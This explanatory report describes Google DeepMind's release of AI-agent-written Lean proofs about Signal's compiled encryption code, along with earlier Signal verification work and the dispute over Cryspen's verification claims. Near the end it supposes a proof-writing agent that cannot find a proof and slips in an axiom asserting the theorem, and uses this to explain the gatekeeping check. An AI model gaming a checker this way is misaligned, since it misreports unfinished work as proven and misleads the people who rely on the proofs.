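# The open release of Google DeepMind's Signal proofs, and how Signal and researchers responded

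## Signal's encryption, and what it means to prove software correct

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published mathematical proofs that compiled code from the messaging app Signal's encryption library has certain stated security properties. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proofs, and a computer program checked every step, according to Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) in *AlphaProof Code*. The proofs concern chats between two people. They do not cover group chats, Signal's servers or key generation, as the anoni.net community (2026) pointed out in *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats*.

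Signal encrypts messages end to end, which means that only the devices of the people talking hold the keys, and the servers that carry the messages cannot decrypt them. The Signal protocol is the published set of rules by which two devices agree on keys and encrypt messages. WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Google Messages also use it (Said and Morio, *From Specs to Apps*, 2026). Signal's own implementation is libsignal, an open-source library written mainly in the programming language Rust.

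### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Alice wants to write to Bob for the first time, and his phone is off. They share no secret yet, and everything they send passes through a server they would rather not have to trust. PQXDH, the key exchange that starts a Signal conversation, has Bob's phone leave public keys on the server in advance. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) lists what Bob uploads: a long-term identity key, a "prekey" that his phone replaces every week or month, a supply of single-use prekeys, and post-quantum prekeys, which should resist a quantum computer. Bob keeps the matching private keys. His identity key signs the longer-lived prekey and all the post-quantum ones so that Alice's phone can check where they came from.

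Alice's phone fetches a bundle of these keys, checks the signatures and makes a single-use key pair. It then does two kinds of calculation. In the first, Diffie-Hellman, each side combines its own private key with the other side's public key, and both get the same number. An eavesdropper who has seen only the public keys cannot feasibly work out that number. Alice's phone does this three or four times with different pairs of keys. Some of the keys are identity keys, which tie the result to Alice and Bob, and others are short-lived.

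A large quantum computer could undo Diffie-Hellman, though, so the phone also takes one of Bob's post-quantum keys and uses it to produce a random secret together with a sealed copy that only Bob's private key can open. Then it combines everything:

SK = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4 ‖ SS)

Here DH1 to DH4 are the Diffie-Hellman results (DH4 is left out if the server has run out of Bob's single-use elliptic-curve prekeys), SS is the post-quantum secret, and ‖ means joining values end to end. KDF is a key derivation function, which is one-way and turns its input into a random-looking key. When Bob's phone comes back online, it receives Alice's public keys, the sealed secret and her first encrypted message, then repeats the calculations and gets the same SK. Someone who recorded the exchange would have to break both the Diffie-Hellman part and the post-quantum part to compute SK.

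PQXDH cannot verify that the identity key on the server belongs to Bob. *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats* (Hess, 2026) explains that a compromised server could hand out a false key, and Alice's phone would then encrypt to the attacker. Alice and Bob can rule this out by comparing "safety numbers" in person. Since 2026 they can also use Automatic Key Verification, a Signal feature that makes such a swap harder to hide and that outside auditors monitor. Kret and Schmidt warn that PQXDH also gives no guarantee of who is at the other end if an attacker already has a quantum computer and interferes during the exchange.

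The Double Ratchet starts from SK and keeps changing the keys from then on. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) builds it from chains of keys. A phone feeds its current chain key into a one-way function and gets two new keys. One encrypts a single message, and the other replaces the current chain key, which the phone deletes. The method is called a ratchet because nobody can work back from a chain key to the earlier ones, though anyone who steals a chain key can compute the later keys in that chain.

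The protocol therefore uses a second ratchet. Every message carries the sender's current Diffie-Hellman public key. When a phone receives a new one, it does a fresh Diffie-Hellman calculation and mixes the result into a root key, from which it derives new chains. It also replaces its own key pair and sends the new public key with its next message. So the message keys change with every message, and the chains start over as the two people take turns replying.

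Until recently all of those later secrets came from Diffie-Hellman. The security firm Quarkslab notes that when Signal introduced PQXDH in 2023, only the first key agreement resisted quantum computers. An attacker could steal keys today, record the traffic that followed, and wait for a quantum computer to recover the rest. In October 2025 Signal therefore added SPQR, the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet. The news site CyberInsider reports that the post-quantum keys and ciphertexts take up over 1,000 bytes each, which is a lot to attach to a short message. SPQR cuts them into chunks and spreads the chunks over many messages, so a new post-quantum secret arrives only occasionally. The chunks include enough redundancy that the receiver can rebuild the whole if some go missing.

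SPQR runs alongside the Double Ratchet, and Signal calls the combination the Triple Ratchet. Each of the two produces its own key for every message. A key derivation function combines these keys into the one that encrypts the message, so an attacker needs both to read it.

### An attacker copies Alice's keys

Alice sends Bob message 10 of their conversation, and at that moment an attacker copies every key that her phone holds for the chat. The attacker does not copy the chat history, which could be read without any keys. The attacker then leaves the phone alone but keeps recording the encrypted traffic. Alice sends message 11, Bob replies with message 12, and Alice answers with message 13.

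- Messages 1 to 10 stay secret, because Alice's phone has deleted their keys and the chains do not run backwards. This is forward secrecy. It has a gap. If Bob's message 7 got held up on the way, Alice's phone has stored the key for it, and an attacker who recorded message 7 in transit can now open it. Perrin and colleagues advise deleting such leftover keys after a while.
- The attacker can read message 11. Its key comes straight from the chain key in the stolen copy.
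- The attacker can read message 12 as well. Bob's phone made a new key pair for it, but combined that pair with Alice's old public key, and the attacker has the private half.
- Message 13 is secret again. On receiving message 12, Alice's phone made a key pair that the attacker has never seen. This is post-compromise security.

Message 13 is safe from an attacker with ordinary computers. If the attacker might one day have a quantum computer, the new Diffie-Hellman keys don't help, and recovery happens only after two new post-quantum secrets have gone into SPQR. The number of messages this takes depends on the traffic, and lost messages can delay it.

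The recovery also works only if the attacker just listens. Suppose the attacker intercepts message 12 instead. With the stolen keys, the attacker can decrypt it, replace Bob's new public key with their own, encrypt it again and send it on. Alice's phone accepts the message and combines its new private key with the attacker's public key, so the attacker can read message 13. By impersonating Alice to Bob in the same way, and continuing the substitution in both ratchets, the attacker can stay between them indefinitely. Perrin and colleagues list this among the attacks that the protocol does not repair. They also list tampering with the phone's random number generator so that its future keys become predictable.

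If the attacker also took Alice's long-term identity key, an easier route is to open new sessions in her name. Signal allows two devices to have several sessions with each other. For these two reasons, Said and Morio find that post-compromise security fails for the conversation as a whole, even though a single session can recover. Whether Signal has post-compromise security therefore depends on the definition, which a proof has to state precisely.

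### Where a flaw can sit

Everything above is protocol design, and a design can be flawed even if the code implements it correctly. For example, Kret and Schmidt show that if Bob didn't sign his prekeys, a malicious server could give Alice forged ones, steal Bob's identity key later and compute SK. The attack would work even though the Diffie-Hellman calculations already involve Bob's identity key.

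Mistakes in the source code can also break a good design. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* gives the examples of an arithmetic slip, a missing bounds check and a wrong state transition. If a Signal programmer forgot the line that deletes a used message key, messages would still go out and arrive and the usual tests would pass, but forward secrecy would be lost.

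Before a processor can run Rust code, a compiler must translate it into machine code. On most current phones this is AArch64 code, the instructions of 64-bit ARM processors. Compilers have bugs, and even a correct one may remove an instruction that wipes a key from memory, because nothing reads that memory afterwards. This is one reason to examine the machine code itself. Nasrabadi (2025), in a doctoral dissertation at Saarland University, presents a framework for doing so with protocol implementations on ARMv8 and RISC-V processors.

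The security company PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes a range of levels from protocol designs down to machine code, each with its own properties to prove and its own tools. A proof at one level does not automatically carry over to the next. Said and Morio describe a "verification gap" between the model researchers analyse and the program people run. The Google DeepMind proofs are an attempt to bridge that gap, from AArch64 code up to properties such as forward secrecy.

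### Specification, proof and Lean

Formal verification means specifying precisely what a program or protocol must do, then proving that it does so, with a computer checking the proof. The specification is the exact statement to be proved, including the assumptions and the attacker's powers. Unlike a test, which tries some inputs, a proof covers every input and every attack within the scope of the specification.

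A small change in the assumptions can reverse the result. The consultancy Symbolic Software used Verifpal, its tool for teaching protocol analysis, on a model of three Signal messages with X3DH, the key exchange that came before PQXDH. In its *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages*, five of six properties hold if the attacker cannot replace the identity keys, and all three messages stay secret even when the long-term keys leak afterwards. The sixth property, authentication of Alice's first message, fails for the known reason that Bob has not answered yet. With the same protocol, all six fail if the attacker can replace the identity keys.

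Google DeepMind's agents wrote their proofs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so that definitions, theorems and proofs all go into one file. Here is a very small theorem, with messages and keys represented as natural numbers (`Nat`):

```lean
def encrypt (key message : Nat) : Nat := message
def decrypt (key ciphertext : Nat) : Nat := ciphertext

theorem decrypt_encrypt (key message : Nat) :
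    decrypt key (encrypt key message) = message := rfl
```

The first two lines define the functions. The theorem is that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original, for every key and every message. The proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity. It works because both sides of the equation are the same once Lean replaces the two functions with their definitions.

Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts or rejects a proof by checking each step against fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the example of proving that 3 is odd, which requires a number k such that 3 = 2k + 1. If k is given as 2, the kernel rejects the proof because 2k + 1 is then 5. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, argues that users need to trust only the kernel, not the automation around it. Those who do not trust that kernel can use one of several independent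 ones or write their own.

The kernel would rightly accept the encryption theorem above, because it is true. But `encrypt` returns the message unchanged, so anyone on the network could read it. The author presumably meant that Bob can recover the message and that nobody else can, but wrote down only the first condition.

Real theorems can be misread in the same way. De Moura describes a version of the compression library zlib that AI translated into Lean, with a proof that decompression always restores the original data. That guarantee is useful, but it would also hold for a program that never made a file smaller. De Moura says AI can write proofs and even draft specifications, but people still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches what they meant.

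A proof about machine code also needs a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does, which adds to what a reader has to read. The specification, this description and the proof checker make up the trusted base, which is everything a reader must accept without proof.

### Two ways to model an attacker

A repaired version of the toy theorem would have to state that nobody else can read the message, which requires defining what anyone else is able to do. Cryptographers have two main kinds of definition for this.

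The symbolic model assumes that encryption is unbreakable. The attacker controls the network and can intercept, replay and forge messages, but can decrypt a ciphertext only with the right key. A symbolic proof can show that no sequence of these actions defeats the protocol, however many conversations run at once, but it cannot show that the ciphers themselves are secure.

In the computational model, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any algorithm with a limited amount of computing power. A computational proof can show that the chance of a break is tiny if certain mathematical problems are hard, but it cannot show that they are hard.

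Signal uses the same identity key to sign prekeys and to perform Diffie-Hellman calculations, but the computational proof of PQXDH that Kret and Schmidt cite assumes that no key does both. Their specification, last updated in January 2024, lists a full proof without that assumption as work still to be done.

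## Earlier proofs about Signal, 2016 to October 2026

WhatsApp's move to the Signal protocol became public in 2015, when the protocol had little documentation and no in-depth security analysis. Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and colleagues published the first proof in 2016, in *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*. They worked out the protocol from Signal's source code, described it mathematically, and proved by hand that its core, the Double Ratchet and the X3DH key exchange, produces secure message keys. PQXDH later replaced X3DH.

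The proof uses the computational model and takes the form of a game. The attacker controls the network and may steal some of the keys. At the end the attacker receives a string, which is either the real key of some message or random, and has to say which. A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance from one half:

Adv = | Pr[correct answer] − 1/2 |

In the extended 2019 version, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues show that any attacker with a noticeable advantage could also break one of the building blocks, for example by solving a Diffie-Hellman problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The rules about which keys the attacker may steal determine which security properties the proof covers. In the test for forward secrecy, for instance, the attacker may steal all of Alice's current keys and must then recognise the key of an earlier message.

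The team found no major flaws, but their proof simplifies Signal. It assumes that Alice's identity key never signs anything, and it does not cover messages that arrive out of order. The core also does not rule out an attack that Frosch and colleagues had found in TextSecure, the app that became Signal. In that attack, Alice writes to a dishonest contact, who arranges for the message to reach Ed. If the message says "you have lost your job", Ed cannot tell that Alice meant it for someone else. Apps can prevent this by identifying the intended recipient in the first messages.

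Although the description came from Signal's code, nobody proved that the two matched. The result is about the design.

At about the same time, Nadim Kobeissi, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Bruno Blanchet wrote a simplified version of Signal in ProScript, a variant of JavaScript. They automatically extracted a model from their own code, not Signal's, and analyzed it with ProVerif, a symbolic prover. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues note that the model had no chains of message keys and allowed only a finite number of sessions. The analysis still revealed a possible attack in which someone who has stolen Bob's keys impersonates another person to Bob.

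The ProVerif proof also showed less about recovery than the term "post-compromise security" suggests. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) points out that the model covered at most three messages and that its attacker had to stay passive from the compromise until the message in question. In the usual definition, the attacker needs to stay passive for only one step in between.

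Alwen, Coretti and Dodis returned to writing proofs by hand in *The Double Ratchet* (2019). Their definition of security includes immediate decryption, which means Bob's phone can read message 8 even if message 7 hasn't arrived. Cheval and colleagues say that proofs written by hand often simplify the protocol and are very hard to check. Google DeepMind's November 2026 release reports errors in one earlier analysis of the Double Ratchet.

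### PQXDH and its specification

Signal published PQXDH in 2023, and within a month researchers had produced machine-checked proofs about it. For *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (2023), Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues worked with Rolfe Schmidt of Signal. They used ProVerif, as well as CryptoVerif for proofs in the computational model. They found no serious flaw in the design, but parts of the specification were too loose to support a proof.

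One arose because the specification did not require developers to encode elliptic-curve and post-quantum keys so that one kind could never be mistaken for the other. ProVerif produced an attack in which a malicious server sends Alice an elliptic-curve key where she expects a post-quantum one. Her phone then computes a secret that the attacker can probably guess. The opposite swap would weaken three of the four Diffie-Hellman results, so adding post-quantum protection could have made the exchange weaker than X3DH alone. Signal's own app was safe because its two kinds of key have different lengths and start with a byte that identifies the type.

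Another problem was that the standard security definition for the post-quantum part, IND-CCA, does not rule out a certain attack. An attacker who has stolen one of Bob's post-quantum private keys could take a secret encrypted for that key and encrypt it again for another of Bob's keys, and Bob's phone would accept it. The theft of one key could then compromise later exchanges, even after Bob had deleted the stolen key. Kyber, the scheme Signal uses, prevents this by mixing the public key into the secret, but other schemes do not.

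Signal changed the specification in response. Version 2 requires distinct encodings and requires apps to tie Bob's post-quantum public key to the first message if the scheme doesn't already do so. The team proved that this version provides secrecy, authentication and forward secrecy, including against an attacker who records traffic and later gets a quantum computer.

These proofs are about the specification. The researchers confirmed that Signal's implementation was not open to the two attacks, but proved nothing about its code. Their models also stop after Alice's first message, so they do not include the Double Ratchet. The models leave out the deletion of single-use keys too, so the team could not prove that PQXDH resists replays, in which an attacker resends an old message.

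### Proofs about code

Signal*, published in 2019 by a group that included Bhargavan, was an early attempt to verify an implementation. The group wrote the protocol in F*, a language that combines programming and proof much as Lean does, and compiled it to WebAssembly, which web browsers can run. Messaging apps could have adopted it in place of a JavaScript library. Because it was a new implementation, its proofs did not apply to the code in Signal's app.

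Much the same is true of a Double Ratchet implementation in DY*, a framework for writing protocol code in F* together with symbolic security proofs. Cheval and colleagues note that the implementation does not handle out-of-order messages and has the weaker recovery property that Kobeissi's team proved.

With SPQR, Signal brought verification into its own development process. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) describes work with the verification company Cryspen that began before the design was final. Signal implemented around a dozen candidate protocols and modelled them in ProVerif, so that it could catch a change that broke a security property while the change was still easy to undo. Cryspen helped write the first models. Signal's engineers maintained them after that, according to *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025).

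A second set of proofs concerns the Rust code. Whenever a developer submits a change, Cryspen's tool hax translates the code into F*, which rechecks the proofs. If a proof fails, the build fails, and the developer has to fix it. Connell and Schmidt say the fix is usually simple, such as returning an error when a value is out of bounds.

The F* proofs establish that core parts of the code compute the right results and that the library never panics. A panic is how a Rust program stops when something has gone wrong. The proofs show that no assertion in SPQR will ever fail. Assertions are conditions that should always hold, and Signal's engineers added many of them and made the app crash if one fails.

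This work covers code that users run, at the level of Rust source, but it does not prove that the code has forward secrecy or post-compromise security. According to Signal's notes accompanying the SPQR code, Signal proved those properties for the ProVerif models, which its engineers wrote by hand. The engineers kept the Rust close to the models so that people could compare the two, but that comparison is not a machine-checked proof. Bhargavan adds that the code proofs cover only the core of SPQR, and that verifying all of Signal's code was "still some distance away".

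### The "Verification Theatre" dispute

SPQR takes its post-quantum cryptography from libcrux, a Cryspen library. Bhargavan described the part that SPQR uses, an implementation of ML-KEM (the standardised form of Kyber), as formally verified for correctness. In November 2025 a bug came to light that made libcrux give wrong results on certain platforms.

Kobeissi, whose consultancy Symbolic Software also makes Verifpal, began publicly criticizing Cryspen a few months later. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), dated 5 February, accuses Cryspen of fixing the November bug without telling the public. It also reports new faults in libcrux and in hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting data to a public key. Signal's signal-crypto package depends on hpke-rs.

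The list of bugs grew to thirteen. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, places nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine is the November bug, in which two versions of the code used different byte orders for a number, which caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. Others include a missing check on public keys and a counter that could overflow and make the program reuse a value meant for a single message. The remaining four are in specifications and proofs, which is more awkward because the library was promoted for its proofs.

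Cryspen replied a week after the first post. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) says that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that developers still have to test and review everything else. He took the blame for the byte-order bug, which was in code that his test machines never ran. He also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", and that Cryspen had started rewriting its documentation to state more precisely what it had proved.

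Kobeissi answered the same day. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (CE Labs is another name for Cryspen on Kobeissi's pages) sets out three errors in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM. The simplest is a rounding mistake. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328 and saves space by shortening some of them to d bits. To restore a shortened number x, the receiver multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds. With whole numbers, that means adding half the divisor before dividing:

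Decompress(x) = ⌊(3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

Cryspen's specification added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down, instead of 2^(d−1). Adding 1664 is correct in the opposite operation, which divides by 3329. For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gave 832 instead of 0.

The Rust code had the right formula, so a proof that it met this specification could never have succeeded, and a serious attempt would have exposed the mistake. It went unnoticed because Cryspen's build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, while its documentation listed the module as verified. In another module, the build accepted a lemma that amounts to the claim that every 12-bit number fits into a single bit.

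Bhargavan's statement is accurate if "verified code" means the program that runs, since the two specification errors left the program correct, but not as a description of what Cryspen had proved. The specification errors had some precedent, as in nine years of work on HACL*, an older verified library, its developers twice had to correct the specifications as well as the code and proofs.

The two sides also disagreed about conduct. Kobeissi says that Cryspen blocked his account, closed his proposed fixes and adopted them four days later under its chief executive's name. Bhargavan does not mention Kobeissi in his post, but asks reviewers to be constructive and patient. Kobeissi also has a commercial interest, because Symbolic Software sells security audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. However, anyone can check the rounding error by hand.

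In April 2026, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* examined hax itself. The SPQR proofs are about the F* translation, so they apply to Signal's Rust only if hax translates it faithfully. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, cite an analysis that found hax's output can differ from Rust's behaviour for certain code patterns. They used hax only on simple functions where they considered it reliable. These findings do not show that any proof about SPQR is wrong.

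### Attacks on forward secrecy in libsignal

The same month, Cheval and colleagues published the first automated analysis of the Double Ratchet that covers out-of-order messages and any number of ratchet steps. The analysis took ProVerif experts several months. They proved forward secrecy and post-compromise security, and showed that the Double Ratchet keeps both properties even if SPQR is completely insecure. They also found three attacks on forward secrecy, which they believe are the first reported for Signal.

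ProVerif automatically found one of these in Signal's specification. The specification describes the protocol in Python, where `None` stands for a missing value. Before Bob has received anything, his record of Alice's public key is `None`. If an attacker sent a message with `None` in place of a key, Bob's phone would detect no change, skip the Diffie-Hellman step and derive a message key that anyone could compute. The researchers found no app with this flaw, because PQXDH sets up the first state differently. Signal corrected the specification in November 2025.

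The other two were in libsignal. In one, an attacker combined parts of two valid messages so that Bob's phone started a new session but decrypted the text with an old one. The phone then saved the unfinished session, including a copy of the private half of Bob's signed prekey. Phones are supposed to delete that key after a while. An attacker who later stole the phone's data and was able to break Kyber could recover the first messages of past sessions that had used no single-use elliptic-curve prekey.

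The last attack was a replay, a possibility the PQXDH analysis had left open. Libsignal refused a first message if it had seen the sender's single-use public key before. But an attacker could alter that key without changing any of the Diffie-Hellman results. Bob's phone would then treat the replayed message as new and create a second session with the same starting secret. The keys in this idle session were not updated as the conversation continued, so stealing them later would expose messages that should have been safe.

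Neither attack worked without a later theft of keys. Signal fixed both within about a week of receiving each report.

The SPQR proofs could not have caught these problems, because the problems came from how libsignal combined PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and the management of several sessions. The researchers used failed ProVerif proofs to work out what to look for, then read the code and wrote tests to confirm that the attacks worked. Their proof of PQXDH and the Double Ratchet together is only partial and covers a single session.

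In September 2026 Said, Morio and colleagues compared a model with the running app. They modified Signal Desktop to record its cryptographic operations and network messages, and used a monitoring program called SpecMon to check whether the model allowed each step. With Tamarin, another symbolic prover, they proved authentication and the secrecy of the first key in a closely related version of the model. This connects a proof to software that people use, but only for the runs that SpecMon observed. SpecMon would miss a fault in code that never ran or a key left in memory.

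### Signal Shot

In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO (the nonprofit that develops Lean) announced Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. De Moura, who co-founded the Lean FRO, names Rolfe Schmidt as Signal's representative and the physicist Max Tegmark as the foundation's.

Before the launch, de Moura's *Why Lean?* (2026) compared the project to the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team used Lean to check a theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze, who still had doubts about his proof.

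Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, divides the work into stages:

- Stage 1A covers protocols. Participants define PQXDH, the Double Ratchet, SPQR and the attacker in Lean, and prove security properties.
- Stage 1B covers functions. They translate Rust code from four of Signal's packages into Lean and prove that individual functions do what they should.
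- Stage 2 connects the protocols to the functions.
- Stage 3 deals with session management (3A) and with the way the protocols work together (3B).

Stage 2 would supply the link SPQR lacks between a model with proven security properties and the Rust code. Stage 3 would cover the part of libsignal where Cheval and colleagues found their attacks. The listed collaborators include several people who worked on the earlier proofs, among them Cremers, Dodis and Bhargavan. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) says that the company also intends to contribute.

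Signal Shot uses a tool called Aeneas to translate Rust functions into Lean functions. Klaus and colleagues explain that a companion program called Charon first converts the Rust into a simpler intermediate language, and Aeneas produces Lean code from that. Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about which parts of a program may change a piece of memory. Because Aeneas relies on those rules, the Lean version can consist of ordinary mathematical functions, without a description of memory. This works only for "safe" Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler enforces the rules.

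A Lean function made by Aeneas can return a value, fail, or never finish. For example, if a Rust function adds 1 to a 32-bit counter that is already at its maximum, the Lean version fails because there is no room for the result. Proving that the function always succeeds requires showing that the counter never gets that high. One of the faults Kobeissi reported in hpke-rs was an overflowing counter.

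Tegmark gives an example from curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic. The library stores each large number in five 64-bit parts, and its programmers wrote the code for speed, which makes it hard to read. The Lean theorem for one function is that the output equals the input modulo a fixed prime p, and that the output and each of its parts stay below certain limits. A reader can learn what the function does from the theorem, without reading the code.

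In April 2026, people wrote the specifications for Signal Shot, and AI agents could write proofs. In May 2026, Klaus and colleagues reported a similar division of labour in their own project on other cryptographic code. AI provers handled routine steps well, while people chose the specifications and found the loop invariants, the facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. They based this on only two AI-proved theorems and some informal experiments.

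Lean programmers can write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean will carry on with a warning. Signal Shot's tools also list each `sorry` and each unproved assumption on the project's website, with a reason. That should make it harder for unchecked proofs to pass as finished, as they had in libcrux.

The size of Signal's code alone makes it hard to verify. In slides from June 2026, the Lean FRO reports that with Lean's standard proof machinery, the time needed to process a program grows faster than the program's length. Its engineers built a replacement, SymM, whose running time grew in proportion to length in a test of up to 1,000 steps. They write that verifying something as large as Signal would be too slow without it.

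Signal Shot also draws on CSLib, a shared library of computer science definitions and theorems in Lean. CSLib's steering committee includes de Moura and two people from Google DeepMind, Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri. Chaudhuri is also the first author of *AlphaProof Code*.

Even if Signal Shot completed every stage, its proofs would cover only the Rust source code. Aeneas does not analyze the compiled code, so the compiler could still introduce bugs.

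The most detailed public account of Signal Shot's progress is Tegmark's presentation of 20 April. It shows a plan for the PQXDH proofs, a handful of functions from SPQR and libsignal (such as addition and multiplication in the arithmetic SPQR uses to split keys into chunks), and a request for help with specifications and proofs. The Lean FRO's June slides describe the project's aims and tools but report no results. A search in early December 2026 found no announcement that Signal Shot had completed any stage by the end of October.

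## What Google DeepMind published on 10 November 2026

Signal Shot's plan begins with the protocols and with single Rust functions, and connects the two later. Google DeepMind's researchers worked on the compiled program instead. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced the results at noon UTC on Tuesday 10 November. The release has four parts:

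- The blog post outlines the project for general readers and links to the technical material.
- The technical report, a PDF by nine researchers, describes the AI system, the theorems and what they assume. It also covers a test in which the team put two old, long-fixed bugs back into Signal's code.
- The web edition of the report has nine sections and three appendices, which go through the Signal protocol and the two kinds of security proof in detail. The researchers built it with Verso, a tool for writing documents about Lean code.
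- The repository google-deepmind/code-verification, on the code-sharing site GitHub, holds the Lean files.

Some of these have more than one title. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) cites the blog post as *Introducing AlphaProof Code* and the web edition as *Formal verification of the Signal protocol implementation*, but the web edition's heading is *AlphaProof Code: Verifying Signal's Security at the Machine-Code Level*.

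Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. This fits the earlier work, in which proofs about code that people run did not cover properties such as forward secrecy. Some press coverage is less precise. According to VPNLab, Google DeepMind says nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol before, with or without AI. Whether that is true depends on how much of an implementation must be verified to count, since Signal and Cryspen had already verified core parts of SPQR's Rust code.

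### What outsiders can get

The Lean files appear to have been public from the first day. Chaudhuri and colleagues dated their report 10 November, linked the repository at the top, and described the Lean development as available. VPNLab, in an article with the same date, linked to the same repository and noted that outside experts can check the proofs. A day later, Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, also reported that the results were online.

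*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes WIRED's statement that the researchers "are releasing" their specification and proof, which could mean that the files had not yet been released. But WIRED published its article on the day of the announcement, so the present tense probably means only that the release was happening that day.

Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) gives the wrong links for both the proofs and the technical paper. The proofs link leads to a repository called alphaproof-nexus-results, and the paper link leads to formal-conjectures, a collection of mathematical conjectures written in Lean. Both repositories belong to Google DeepMind, which may explain the mix-up.

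The licence is unclear. Newzroom dot Africa describes the material as open-sourced, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind released it for public use, but neither names a licence. A search in early December 2026 found no article that did, and none that described files added after the first day. The licence matters because, although anyone can read a public repository, a project such as Signal Shot would need permission to copy the specifications into its own code.

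Google DeepMind released AlphaProof Code's output, but apparently not the agents that produced it. Chaudhuri and colleagues offer their "Lean development", and Newzroom dot Africa lists specifications, theorems and proofs in the release. Antipov notes that the company announced no commercial launch, and the early December search found no announcement that it had released the agents in any other form.

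The repository does have to include one component of AlphaProof Code, the formal description of what AArch64 instructions do. The theorems about machine code refer to this description, so Lean could not check them without it.

Outsiders can therefore check the existing proofs without trusting or having the agents, but they can't use the same agents to write new ones. This will matter when Signal changes its code, because the proofs concern version 0.105.4 of libsignal and a later version will contain different instructions. Compiling the same version with other settings may also change the instructions. Some of the old proofs would probably still work, but somebody would have to repair the rest by hand or with other AI systems.

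### The authors

Six of the nine authors work at Google DeepMind: Swarat Chaudhuri, Andrew Ferraiuolo, Anton Kovsharov, Tej Chajed, Charles Sutton and Pushmeet Kohli. The other three, Sam Schlesinger, Karn Seth and Jonathan Katz, work at Google. Katz, a cryptographer, co-wrote a standard textbook that teaches the game-based style of proof that Cohn-Gordon and colleagues used for Signal in 2016.

No one from Signal is on the list, whereas Rolfe Schmidt of Signal co-wrote the 2023 analysis of PQXDH. *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung*, an article on the German smart-home site (Schock, 2026), reports that Signal employees did give feedback on the method.

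Antipov says five people directed the agents but does not name them. The other authors presumably worked on other parts of the project, such as the AI system or the report.

### From a security goal to an accepted proof

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three components of AlphaProof Code: an agent that writes specifications under human guidance, a description of AArch64 instructions, and a team of agents that write proofs on their own.

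The work starts from a goal in ordinary language, such as keeping Alice's earlier messages secret if someone steals her keys. To turn this into a Lean statement, someone has to decide which messages count as earlier, which keys the thief gets and what else the thief can do. In the part of the blog post that Schneier quotes, Kohli and Chaudhuri write that researchers did this together with "a mix of models" and that human experts reviewed every specification. Antipov names two of the models as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

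Here, unlike in Signal Shot as of April, AI also helped write the specifications, and people were responsible for catching its mistakes. This takes careful reading, because a wrong specification can look reasonable, as Cryspen's rounding formula did.

The specification then has to be connected to the program. A processor has a few dozen registers, which are small slots that each hold one number, and a large memory. Each instruction changes some of these in a fixed way. For example, the AArch64 instruction `add x0, x1, x2` adds the numbers in registers x1 and x2 and puts the result in x0. Since a register has only 64 bits, the sum wraps around if it gets too large:

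x0 := (x1 + x2) mod 2^64

A formal description of AArch64 contains a rule like this for each kind of instruction the program uses. To prove something about a function, one applies the rules in sequence, from the function's starting state to its final state. Loops need an extra argument, because the proof has to work for any number of repetitions.

Memory makes this harder, because machine code lacks the rules that Aeneas relies on in safe Rust. If a function should not change Alice's chain key, the proof has to show that none of its writes overwrites the bytes that store the key. Proving this by hand takes a lot of tedious work.

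Agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon wrote these proofs without supervision. A step the report calls gatekeeping accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the specification people approved.

The last condition is important, because the kernel by itself checks only that a proof matches the theorem in front of it. It has no record of which theorem people wanted, or of which assumptions they would tolerate. Take the toy functions `encrypt` and `decrypt` from earlier. An agent that could not find a proof might write this:

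```lean
axiom shortcut (key message : Nat) :
    decrypt key (encrypt key message) = message

theorem decrypt_encrypt (key message : Nat) :
    decrypt key (encrypt key message) = message :=
  shortcut key message
```

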